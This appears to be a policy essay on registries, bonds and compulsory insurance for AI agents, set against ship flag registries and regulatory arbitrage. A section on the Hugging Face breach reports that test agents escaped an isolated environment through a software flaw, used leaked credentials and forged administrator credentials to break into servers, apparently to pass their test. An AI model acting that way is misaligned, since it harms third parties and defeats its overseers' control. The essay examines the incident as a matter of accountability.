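# Registries for AI agents and the risk of flags of convenience

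## How ships are registered and what registering an AI agent would mean

An agent registry is a public or private record that links an AI agent to a responsible person and to facts about the agent. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on its own, such as buying goods, making contracts or running code, to reach a goal. Legislators and legal scholars have proposed several such registries, some of which would require a bond or an insurance policy for each entry. The aim is for anyone harmed by an agent to be able to find someone to sue and collect damages.

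Merchant shipping has used a comparable system for about a century. A ship in international trade must be registered in some country, and its owner can choose among many. People in maritime policy have long argued about whether this choice has made shipowners less accountable. The same question applies to AI agents because the people and firms that deploy them could also choose where to register them.

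### What registration does for a ship

No country owns the high seas, so a ship there would be outside any country's law if it were not registered in one. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the United Nations agency for shipping. According to its *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, registration generally establishes a ship's nationality and gives the registering state the right to protect the ship in international law. That state, whose law governs the ship at sea, is called the ship's flag state.

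The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea contains the main rules. Under Article 91, every state sets its own conditions for registering ships and granting them its nationality and flag. It must issue documents to the ships it accepts. There must also be a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, but the convention doesn't define the phrase, and lawyers still dispute its meaning.

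Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a ship only one flag and gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, except where treaties provide otherwise. A ship that switches between two flags to suit its owner cannot claim either nationality, and other states may treat it as stateless, which allows foreign warships to board it. After a collision on the high seas, only the flag state or the accused sailor's own state may prosecute (Article 97), so the owner's choice of flag partly determines who can prosecute.

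The flag state takes on duties in return. Article 94 obliges it to exercise its jurisdiction and control effectively. Among other things, it must:

- keep a register with the names and particulars of its ships, very small ones excepted
- apply its own law to each ship and to the master, officers and crew
- have a qualified surveyor examine each ship before registration and at suitable intervals afterwards
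- see that each ship has a qualified master and a crew adequate in skill and number
- hold an inquiry when one of its ships, in an incident on the high seas, kills or seriously injures another country's nationals or does serious damage to another country's ships or to the marine environment.

Article 94 provides a mild remedy when a flag state neglects its duties. Another state that has clear grounds to think the flag state is not exercising proper jurisdiction and control over a ship may report the facts to the flag state, which must investigate and then act "if appropriate". Countries have stronger powers under port state control, which allows them to inspect and detain foreign ships that enter their ports. Compensation is a separate matter. Most shipowners cover their liability to others through protection-and-indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are mutual insurers controlled by the shipowners.

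Registries differ because Article 91 lets each state set its own conditions. A closed registry accepts only ships tied to the country through ownership or crew, while an open registry accepts ships whose owners have no other tie to the country. Critics call open registries flags of convenience, implying that owners choose them to avoid stricter rules. Open registries are now widely used, and IMO focuses on making flag states meet their duties rather than on who may register where. It also requires an identification number for each ship and another for the company and registered owner, so that a ship's history can still be traced after it changes flag.

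No binding international rules govern the act of registration itself. A 1986 United Nations convention would have set such rules. Its stated aim was to make those who manage and operate a ship "readily identifiable and accountable". The convention needs 40 states with more than a quarter of the world's tonnage to come into force, and by March 2020 only 15 had joined. In 2025 the IMO's legal committee decided to draft guidelines instead, which it planned to complete in 2027.

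### What an AI register could list

A ship register lists ships, but it is less obvious what an AI register would list. A proposal may refer to the model, the agent in use or a company that an agent runs, and each kind of entry would hold different information.

The model is the trained neural network that an agent runs on. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes a national register for the most advanced models, which she first proposed with two colleagues in 2023. The developer would file the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, the sources of the data, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The government would keep the file confidential. Registration would require only disclosure, not any particular test or safety standard. Officials would learn from the file what developers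 are building, but it would be little help to someone with a claim, since many people may have agents running on the same model.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent instance as the model together with its memory, tools and other basic functions, running for a particular user. The paper compares an instance to a running copy of a computer program. Two instances of one model can have different users and behave differently, so a registry entry for an instance can point to one responsible person. The agent would show others an agent ID, which the registry can trace to that person.

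Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe what an agent's registry entry might contain, drawing on a workshop of 25 specialists held that August. It would list the models behind the agent, the evaluations they had undergone, the firm that provides the agent, the person or firm on whose behalf it acts, what it may do and who authorised it. The entry could also include further fields, such as the agent's purpose. The agent's ID would work like a licence plate, meaning little by itself but traceable through a third-party registry when something goes wrong. Unlike ship registries, the scheme participants wanted would follow agents as people copy or merge them, and would suit an agent lasting 20 milliseconds as well as one lasting 20 years.

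Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start such a scheme without new law. A draft bill in the United States would create a public one, which Senator Warner's office (2026) describes as a registry of trusted, secure agents at the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), covered agents and their providers would have to register before acting for a user, and the agents would have to keep real-time records of their actions that the user can see. Registration may also require a financial guarantee. In Werbach's *Agents, Inc*, the lowest tier gives an agent only a unique identifier, while the highest requires a surety bond, a third party's promise to pay claims up to a fixed sum.

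In an AI-run company, an AI agent conducts the business of a registered legal entity. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would allow such companies inside a temporary test programme. An applicant would give names and addresses, past convictions and civil judgments, a description of the business and its risks, a plan for winding the test down, and proof of adequate capital. Each approved company would receive a registration number. Its sole owner, the "member", would have to be an entity formed under Delaware law.

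Here the entry creates a new defendant as well as helping a claimant find the deployer. The company can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) explain in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that the owner would not be liable for the company's debts unless the owner failed to fund it properly or used it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. An agent registry need not limit the owner's liability in this way. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a similar company, owned by identifiable humans and run by AIs. The law would treat an act as the company's only if it carried a digital certificate.

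### Who is involved when an agent does harm

The people and firms with a stake in a claim are:

- the developer, which trains the model on which the agent runs
- the deployer, which puts the agent to work and on whose behalf it acts (some sources write "principal" or "user")
- the counterparty, which deals with the agent, for example by selling it goods
- the injured third party, whom the agent harms without any dealings between them.

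One firm can be both developer and deployer. The agent is not on the list because AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues note. A claimant needs a human or an organisation to sue, and under the Delaware proposal that organisation could be the company the agent manages.

Counterparties can protect themselves in ways that third parties cannot. Under the Delaware House of Representatives draft, the company must tell a counterparty, before they deal, who owns it, its registration number, that it has a liability shield, when the test should end and where to complain. The counterparty can then walk away, raise its price or ask for a deposit. If it goes ahead, it accepts the Delaware Court of Chancery as the only place to settle a dispute over the deal. The draft limits tests to counterparties and its definitions exclude individuals from that group, so these companies would deal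 with other businesses. Applicants must also describe the risks to people who are not counterparties, but those people would get no notice and have no deal to refuse.

### An invented case in three countries

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where to register or operate to come under weaker rules, and each step may be lawful. Both sides of the debate take the possibility seriously. Nay, who heads the company leading Delaware's work with industry, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, warn that AI-run business will move offshore, out of reach of any court, if the United States offers it no legal home. Critics fear that the American rules will themselves be too weak.

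Suppose a wholesaler of machine parts in country A wants an agent to collect competitors' prices from the web. Country A requires $1 million of liability insurance for such an agent. Country B registers any agent for $200, asks for a name and an email address, and requires no insurance. The wholesaler forms a company in B, puts $10,000 in its account and registers the agent in B under the company's name. Some weeks later the agent sends so many requests to a hosting service in country C that a dental clinic's booking system fails for four days. The clinic, which had never heard of the agent or the wholesaler, loses $60,000.

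The clinic must first find someone to claim against. Its records show network addresses, but these can change and several users may share one. If the agent displayed an ID, the clinic can ask the register in B, and B's law decides whether the register must answer. In the scheme of Hadfield and colleagues, a neutral third party could hold the sensitive data and release it through due process. But a court order from C may have no force in B. Even the more careful Delaware House of Representatives draft keeps application records out of public view. Officials may pass them to other agencies, including foreign regulators, but the draft does not list private claimants among the recipients. If B's register does answer, the clinic learns the name of the company in B but may not learn the wholesaler's.

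Next, the clinic needs a defendant over whom a court has personal jurisdiction, meaning legal power, and an address at which to serve the papers. Hadfield argues that agents need registration for roughly this reason. An email address in B does little to meet these needs. A court in C might well accept the case because the damage happened there, but the company has no office or money in C, so the clinic would have to ask the courts in B to enforce the judgment. To sue the wholesaler in A, the clinic would need evidence that the wholesaler was the one using the agent. It could sue the developer if the applicable law makes developers liable for what agents do. Hadfield treats that liability as a choice for legislators, which registration does not settle.

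More than one country's law may apply. Courts in many countries would apply the law of the place of damage to a claim like this one, so C's law would decide whether the company was liable. B's law could still decide whether the company's owner shares its debts, so the clinic could win against the company but lose against the wholesaler that owns it. The Delaware draft makes the same distinction. Delaware law governs the company's liability for wrongs to others "unless principles governing choice of law require otherwise", but the draft makes no such exception for the owner's liability.

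If the clinic wins a $60,000 judgment against a company with $10,000, it can collect at most $10,000, before paying lawyers in two countries. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because its assets are smaller than the damages a court could award. The clinic bears the other $50,000 itself unless it can recover it from the wholesaler or the developer. If the wholesaler had registered in A, an insurance policy would have covered the whole loss. A minimum-capital rule in B would have helped only if the required amount were high enough, and the Delaware draft leaves its own minimum for the Secretary of State to set.

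Country C could try to protect its residents without B's help, for example by ordering hosting services to refuse uninsured agents, wherever they are registered. This would work only if the services could tell agents from other traffic.

What happens to the clinic depends on four disputed questions that only evidence can settle. The first is whether the defendant named in a register will be able to pay. The second is whether insurers, where the law requires insurance, will police what deployers do or just collect premiums and settle claims. The third is whether registers will lower their standards to win business, as B did in the invented case, or have some reason to keep them up. The fourth is whether the country where the harm occurs can enforce its own rules on an agent that another country has registered.

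## The case for registering agents so that harm can be traced

The argument for registration starts with the problem the clinic faced first in the invented case, which was finding someone to claim against. A court cannot summon a defendant nobody has named, and a regulator cannot inspect a system it does not know exists, so even a strict rule on AI does little until someone can find the people it binds. Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar at Johns Hopkins University, has made this argument since 2023, first about models and then about agents.

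### Why a state needs to know who is there

Hadfield calls the missing quality "legibility", a term she takes from James Scott's work on the modern state. Rulers who wanted to tax land first had to map the plots and record who owned them. They also needed people to have fixed names, and the Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames from the fourth century BCE. Today American law requires registration of companies, doctors, cars, pesticides, medical devices and much else. The state can also withdraw registration as a penalty, and a doctor who loses it can no longer practise.

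AI systems used to be easy to trace because firms built most of them for one purpose, and a known bank or employer used them. In Hadfield's account, large general-purpose models changed this. Other firms can build almost anything on them, even their developers cannot fully predict what they will do, and a few companies hold most of the knowledge about them. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, but it cannot examine the inner workings of a model it can reach only through the developer's servers. The United States registers the companies that make models, and some products that contain AI, but not the models themselves.

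Agents create a similar difficulty for courts. A user may give an agent a general instruction and leave it to trade for weeks, so a cheated customer sees only the agent. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, compares such an agent to a business from another American state. States usually require an outside business to name someone local whom claimants can sue in the state's courts. An agent "doing business" in the state would likewise need a person or firm legally responsible for its actions, and would have to disclose their name in every transaction. Hadfield adds that tracing costs money even when it is possible. When rights are expensive to enforce, people enforce them less often, and careless deployers have less to fear.

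Knowing who deployed an agent does not guarantee that a claim against them will succeed, however. Courts mostly hold people responsible for what they should have foreseen, and Hadfield expects courts to struggle when an agent does something its deployer never imagined. She therefore wants legislators to write clear liability rules as well. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, are more confident about existing law, arguing that a deployer need only foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. They add that agents have exceeded their instructions in enough published incidents that no deployer can call such conduct unforeseeable. If they are right, a register would be useful to claimants even before legislators settle who is liable.

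### What developers would tell the government

Before registries were proposed for agents, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) proposed in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments register models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The registry would be confidential and hold only descriptions, not the models or training data themselves. Developers that submitted inadequate or deceptive descriptions would face substantial penalties, including at least removal from the register. The law would forbid anyone to deploy or use an unregistered model.

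*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a longer report that Hadfield co-wrote, works out the details. Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The entry would also describe the hardware, the security around the model and how the developer monitors it after release. The government would run the register with little outsourcing.

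McKernon and colleagues would fine developers a share of their annual turnover, because no fixed sum would suit both small academic teams and some of the richest companies in the world. EU data-protection law already works this way, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. But McKernon and colleagues rely mainly on customers for enforcement and treat fines as the second line.

### How buyers would enforce the register

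The same device appears in Hadfield's proposals for models and for agents. It would work as follows:

1. The law makes registration a condition of supplying a model, or using an agent to trade, in the country. The registrar gives each entry an identifier that outsiders can look up.
2. Commercial buyers of a model must check that identifier, and so must anyone who does business with an agent. A firm that skips the check risks a penalty, as an employer does if it fails to check that a new worker may work in the country.
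3. A foreign developer or deployer that wants these customers has to register, even if it has no office or property in the country for a court to seize.
4. If officials discover a serious danger, they suspend the registration. The next check fails and law-abiding customers stop using the model or dealing with the agent.

Hadfield describes the last step as an off-switch. It requires frequent checks, perhaps every time a customer's software calls the model, because a dangerous model could stay in use for months between yearly checks.

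McKernon and colleagues expect the device to work best between businesses. Phone makers and software firms would demand a guarantee of registration from their suppliers, whereas prosecuting individuals would waste public money. Hadfield leaves open what should happen when a firm downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and uses it only internally. The firm may have no supplier to ask for a guarantee, and the developer cannot take the copies back.

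Revoking registration would probably be less effective for agents than for models. A developer cannot quickly replace a model that was very expensive to train, but a deployer whose agent loses its registration could register a nearly identical one under another company's name the same day, unless the registrar checks whether the same person is behind both companies.

Buyer checks would leave companies that register agents with much less choice than shipowners have. A shipowner picks the flag, but under Hadfield's scheme the customer's country decides which registers count. If country C accepted only its own register, the wholesaler in the invented case could not satisfy customers there with an entry in B's $200 register. It could if C recognised foreign registers without examining them.

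The checks also require a transaction. The dental clinic had no transaction with the wholesaler's agent, and the hosting service saw only ordinary web requests.

### A design that needs no new law

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more modest scheme from the August 2026 workshop, in which checks are optional and a third party keeps the register.

Suppose a deployer wants an agent to buy spare parts. The agent first registers with a third-party registry, which links it to the deployer and issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". This identifier shows a seller that the agent is linked to a legal person, but not who that person is. In existing login systems, "pairwise" means that each service receives a different identifier for the same user, so that services cannot combine their data about that user.

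The seller then decides how much to check. For a $20 order, it might ignore the identifier or just confirm that it exists. For a $200,000 order, it could ask the registry for parts of the agent's profile, such as proof that the deployer authorised a purchase of that size. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for riskier activities, including opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. The neutral party could hold the link between the identifier and the deployer's name in escrow and release it only through due process.

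The registry would have to record each agent's ancestry to keep track of copies, altered copies (forks) and mergers. One reason to want such a record, according to Chan and colleagues, is that an agent could split a harmful task among sub-agents, and an ID could connect their activities to the agent that created them.

The law would still have to define where one agent ends and another begins. Hadfield thinks it can, since it already draws artificial boundaries around companies. The boundary may not matter to a claimant as long as every copy can be traced to the same deployer, but it matters more to a registrar who wants to suspend one faulty copy without stopping the others.

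Hadfield and colleagues say companies could start without a new law or public body by building on existing and proposed technical standards. That would be faster than introducing a national register, but Hadfield wrote in her article on legal infrastructure that private schemes can govern only their members and the parties to a transaction. In her view, claims by outsiders require public registration. The clinic is such an outsider and has no contract that would oblige the registry to answer.

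The proposal also doesn't say who would choose the registry. Without a law, the deployer would choose it, and a deployer that expects claims against it has reason to prefer a registry that checks little and answers slowly. Sellers and payment companies could refuse identifiers from careless registries, but only if they could tell which registries were careless.

Website privacy seals are a discouraging precedent. TRUSTe, later TrustARC, certified websites' privacy policies. According to Chan and colleagues, it often did so without any checks, and research by Edelman found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Untrustworthy sites apparently had the most to gain from a seal that was easy to get. Chan and colleagues suggest public oversight of certifiers and a duty to disclose how they work. For agent registries, this would require the new law and public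 body that the August design is meant to avoid.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hadfield and colleagues point to an incident in July 2026, the month before their workshop, when AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies involved have published accounts of the incident.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI was testing how well these models could exploit software flaws, and had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability. It meant to keep the agents in an isolated environment, but on 8 July they began exploiting a flaw in an internal service for software packages, which gave them internet access. They then looked online for material that would help them pass the test. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between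 11 and 13 July they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production server processes. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, went through more than 17,000 recorded events, and reported the matter to the police. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the company knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered the agents. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

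OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the break-in to OpenAI's agents on 20 July. An alert the day before had led OpenAI's staff to an account at a third company, where the agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its models were responsible.

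It therefore took a week from the end of the intrusion to identify the deployer, even though two technically expert companies were cooperating. Hugging Face held clues that might eventually have led it to OpenAI, but a dental clinic would probably not have found or understood them. Once the public knew whose agents they were, legal action could begin. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued on 16 November over this and other alleged attacks. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

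An agent ID in Hugging Face's records could have shortened that week to the time it takes to look up an ID in a registry. But these agents would probably not have shown one. OpenAI never intended them to deal with outsiders, so it had no reason to register them. They entered with other people's credentials and sent some of their traffic through unrelated services. They had also forged administrator credentials for OpenAI's package service, and agents able to do that might well steal or forge an ID. Chan and colleagues list stolen IDs among the weaknesses of any agent ID scheme.

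OpenAI could have attached an ID to all traffic leaving its test environment, so that the agents would not have had to present it themselves. But some agents got past the company's network controls, so their traffic might still have lacked the ID. The breach is good evidence that victims need a way to trace agents, but weaker evidence that a registry would provide one when a deployer loses control.

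### Registers that already exist

The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, chiefly those for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that buys machine parts or collects prices would normally fall outside it. The provider, the firm that puts the system on the market, usually makes the entry, and private deployers do not have to register each agent they run. According to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026), the EU has postponed its requirements for the listed systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It kept the rule, explained in Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, that providers must register even systems they consider exempt from high-risk status, which lets officials see who is claiming the exemption.

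Hadfield notes that China has registers for algorithms and chatbots. Under rules from 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion must file its name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment with the internet regulator. The filing identifies the company that offers the service, but not a customer who uses the service to run an agent.

Software developers have built registries of their own. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a token that points to a file describing the agent and how to reach it. Anyone with a blockchain address can register, and the standard does not require proof of who controls the address. A counterparty can confirm that it is dealing with the same agent as last month, but if the agent cheats, the entry might not name anyone to sue.

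None of these registers verifies the legal person behind each agent in use. The EU and Chinese registers name a company, though usually the provider rather than the deployer, while an ERC-8004 entry may name no one. Blycha and colleagues find the same gap in the protocols agents use to reach tools and communicate with each other, and in the login systems companies use to manage agents. These can show that an agent exists and which systems it may enter, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority.

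### Privacy

A register that links every agent to a person would also record a good deal about what people do. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and make others reluctant to voice new ideas. A leak could show criminals which agents handle valuable business and which services they use, and so where to attack. Hadfield and colleagues point out that people without agents could be affected too, because they may have to keep proving to websites that they are not machines.

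Pseudonyms and escrow address part of this objection. Most counterparties would never learn the deployer's name, and low-risk activities might need no ID, just as people can pay cash without showing a passport. But these protections also make it harder for claimants to identify the deployer. A company's address for legal papers is normally public, so a creditor can look it up in minutes, whereas the clinic would first have to persuade a court or an escrow holder to release a name. Chan and colleagues compare the escrow holder to an internet provider that gives customer details to criminal investigators, and they leave open who else should be able to ask. A short deadline for answering private claimants who can show evidence of harm would help, though somebody would have to enforce it.

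### Deployers who will not register

Hadfield and colleagues argued in 2023 that a register would be useful even though most of those who comply would be people who mean no harm. Criminals have no reason to register, but once honest developers have done so, officials can concentrate on those who have not. Officials could also act before anyone had proved damage, because using an unregistered model would be unlawful.

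This reply is more convincing for models than for agents. Training a frontier model takes so much money and computing power that few organisations can do it, so officials can hope to notice one that has not registered. But an unregistered agent can look like a person or an ordinary program. Chan and colleagues doubt that services could demand IDs from everything that connects to them if they also deal with traditional software, which has none. They suggest separate channels for agents, with faster access to encourage their use, but an agent sent to steal data could still use the ordinary website.

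Compulsory checks would still make some crimes harder. Banks and sellers of computing power could turn unregistered agents away, as banks already refuse customers who won't identify themselves. Hadfield and colleagues expect some of these agents to move to cryptocurrencies, where nobody has to prove who they are.

Registration would have the most effect on deployers who have a business to protect and customers who check for it. Others would register willingly but as cheaply as the rules allow, like the wholesaler with its $10,000 company in B. Their victims could find a name in the register, but whether the named party had any money to compensate them would depend on what else the law required.

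## The case for requiring a bond or insurance

In the invented case, the dental clinic could still have lost $50,000 even if it had learned the name of the company in B on the first day, because the company had only $10,000. Some legal scholars therefore want registration to be backed by money that can compensate people for such losses. A deployer could post a bond, buy liability insurance or pay into a common fund, and the choice affects who ultimately bears the loss.

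Developers' contracts do little to fill the gap. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic cap the developer's liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A deployer that pays $3,000 a year for an agent could therefore recover about $3,000 from the developer if the agent deleted its customer database. The clinic signed no contract, so the cap does not apply to it, but it would still have to show that the developer is legally liable.

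### Three tiers of registration

Werbach, who teaches law and business at the University of Pennsylvania, wants a register to make funds available as well as identify the responsible person. His design has three tiers:

- **Basic** registration gives the agent a unique identifier, so that courts and regulators can refer to that particular agent.
- **Standard** registration also gives the agent defined attributes and makes it a "legal-governance object", a new legal category. The deployer gains legal protections in return, which should encourage firms to register voluntarily.
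- **Full** registration requires a surety bond, which the deployer posts through a smart contract, and a Ricardian contract for settling disputes.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out when set conditions are met. A Ricardian contract is an agreement that people can read as a legal document and software can process as data. A bonded agent might combine them as follows:

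1. Before the agent starts work, the deployer or its surety locks $100,000 in the smart contract.
2. The Ricardian contract names an arbitrator and the kinds of claim the arbitrator will hear.
3. Someone who has lost money looks up the agent's ID and sends the arbitrator a claim with evidence.
4. If the arbitrator accepts the claim, a signed decision causes the smart contract to release the money.

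The claimant could collect without enforcement by a court in B, even if the company there had closed. But someone must still decide whether the agent caused the damage, which software cannot determine from a blockchain. The clinic is also not a party to the Ricardian contract, so that contract or the law would have to let outsiders use the procedure.

Under ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard for trade between AI agents, a client puts payment in escrow, a provider submits the work and an evaluator settles the job. *The bond should pay the victim* (2026), a position paper from the blockchain network Moonbeam, notes that the standard's drafters have yet to decide where a provider's bond goes when the work goes wrong. Paying it to the client would not help the clinic, which never hired an agent.

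The legal protections in Werbach's design come from company law. The incentive to register is limited liability, under which owners risk only what they have put in. The safeguard is veil-piercing, which lets a court make owners pay when they have abused the company form.

However, the protections start at the Standard tier, while only the Full tier requires a bond. The wholesaler would probably choose Standard registration. If that limited its liability, the clinic could be worse off than with no register, since it might otherwise have sued the wholesaler directly. Werbach would match the structures to the risk, so legislators could reserve limited liability for bonded agents, or require Full registration for the riskier ones. They would then have to decide which agents are risky, and might not include one that collects prices from websites.

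In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson considers whether agents should hold assets themselves, as banks must hold capital, but concludes that this cannot work today because agents cannot legally own anything. A bond avoids this problem because the money belongs to a person or company until a claim succeeds.

### Who bears the loss

A financial firm pays the clinic under either a surety bond or a liability policy. A surety can then demand the money back from the deployer, whereas an insurer normally absorbs the loss, apart from any deductible, and covers it from the premiums of all its customers.

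The table shows who would end up paying the clinic's $60,000 if B had required a bond or insurance of at least that amount. It ignores legal costs, premiums and deductibles.

| Arrangement | Clinic | Company in B | Wholesaler | Surety or insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bond or insurance | $50,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Bond | $0 | $10,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Bond, with the wholesaler's guarantee | $0 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
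| Liability insurance | $0 | $0 | $0 | $60,000 |

A surety will usually ask the owner for collateral or a guarantee before it issues a bond, because it does not want to bear $50,000 of the loss. The guarantee undoes much of the benefit the wholesaler hoped to get from a separate company. It also gives the wholesaler more reason to supervise the agent than an insurance policy that simply pays the claim would.

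Bonds have another advantage while agents are new. A surety mainly needs to know whether the deployer could repay it, which it can judge from ordinary accounts. An insurer also has to estimate how often the agent will do damage. But an honest small firm with few assets may be unable to get a bond without locking up cash it needs, so insurance would suit it better.

Either arrangement pays only up to a limit. If the agent had disrupted twenty clinics that lost $60,000 each, a $60,000 bond would pay each clinic $3,000, and the $1 million policy that country A requires would pay each $50,000.

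### Proposals for compulsory insurance

Car insurance is the usual model for compulsory insurance. Massachusetts began requiring it in 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

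*Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for doing something similar with AI. The report came from the Institute for Law & AI, with co-authors from a Japanese insurance group. It recommends strict liability for some AI harms, meaning that the victim would not have to prove carelessness, and compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. One concern is that someone who misuses AI, such as a terrorist group, would be liable but might have too little money within a court's reach. The report therefore suggests that legislators might require developers and providers to carry insurance or show that they could pay.

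They doubt that insurance could cover the worst disasters, which might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. For these disasters they propose wider use of punitive damages, which a court adds on top of compensation. If a developer's system nearly caused a catastrophe, a court could then make the developer pay for the risk it took while it still had the money.

*Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, by the law firm Clifford Chance and SoftBank's chief legal officer, would put the duty on deployers instead, requiring those who use high-risk AI to buy insurance or pay into a pooled fund. If the deployer had followed approved practices, the insurer or fund would compensate victims without proof of fault, much as New Zealand does for accidents.

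A fund might be better for the clinic. It could pay even if nobody traced the agent, as some countries' funds do for victims of hit-and-run drivers, whereas the clinic couldn't claim on an insurance policy until it found out who held the policy. But Clifford Chance admits that the scheme would need substantial international coordination and probably years of work. Until then, the wholesaler could avoid country A's rule by registering in country B, unless A applied the rule to everyone who deploys agents from its territory.

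The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Under America's Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys private insurance, the industry shares the cost of larger accidents, and the government backs both. CSIS thinks the comparison has limits because the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, whereas businesses everywhere use AI models and one defect could harm thousands of them at once.

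CSIS recommends a database of AI incidents, a review of the exclusions that insurers are adding to their policies, licensed auditors, and government support for catastrophic losses, but it doesn't propose compulsory insurance. A mandate would amount to a ban if insurers refused to sell the required policy. Blycha and colleagues have a similar worry about strict liability, which they think would deter people from using agents at all unless there were some way to manage the risk, such as insurance.

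### What insurers were selling in late 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, and insurers paid AI-related claims under general liability, professional or cyber policies that they had not priced to cover AI risks. The industry calls this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from such policies, according to a July 2026 industry study summarised in Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

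Insurers have begun to withdraw this cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes two narrower versions, one limited to personal and advertising injury and the other to harm from a firm's products and completed work. ISO's definition of generative AI includes models that produce text or code, so it would include most current agents.

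The insurer W. R. Berkley filed wording that excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a defendant could lose its cover just because the claimant alleged that AI was involved. A well-advised claimant would then have reason to leave the agent out of the complaint, even if the agent's ID was the best evidence of who was responsible.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and that by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Insurers don't always use the exclusions they file, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own. A lawyer Jergler interviewed in July expected the extent of use to become clear only as policies came up for renewal. By September, thousands of commercial general liability policies carried ISO's generative AI exclusion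 (Rosanes, 2026). ISO was also drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

Some insurance brokers object to broad AI exclusions in policies. In October John Doyle, head of the broker Marsh, told Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, that such exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

Even without an exclusion, a general liability policy might not have paid the clinic. These policies mainly cover injury and damage to physical property, while the clinic lost income because its booking system failed. A professional or technology policy would fit better, but *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through professional policies too.

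Meanwhile a few firms sell dedicated AI cover. CSIS describes several products, and Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes one for smaller businesses:

- Munich Re has sold its aiSure policy since 2018. It pays when an AI system's measured performance falls below an agreed level.
- Armilla, with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers inaccurate output, underperformance and regulatory violations, up to $25 million per customer.
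- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up that certifies and insures agents, offers up to $50 million.
- Cowbell will sell a policy for American businesses that deploy agents from 1 January 2027. It covers incidents such as an agent exceeding its authority or acting without a required approval, and pays for the deployer's own losses as well as claims by others.

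Cowbell's policy is the closest to what a compulsory scheme for deployers would need. The third-party claims Insurance Journal lists include discrimination, copyright infringement, bodily injury and property damage, but not a stranger's lost income. A law requiring insurance would therefore have to specify what the policy must cover as well as how much.

The limits insurers offer would easily cover a claim like the clinic's and are far above the $1 million that country A requires, but they are too low for the largest developers. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in October 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case.

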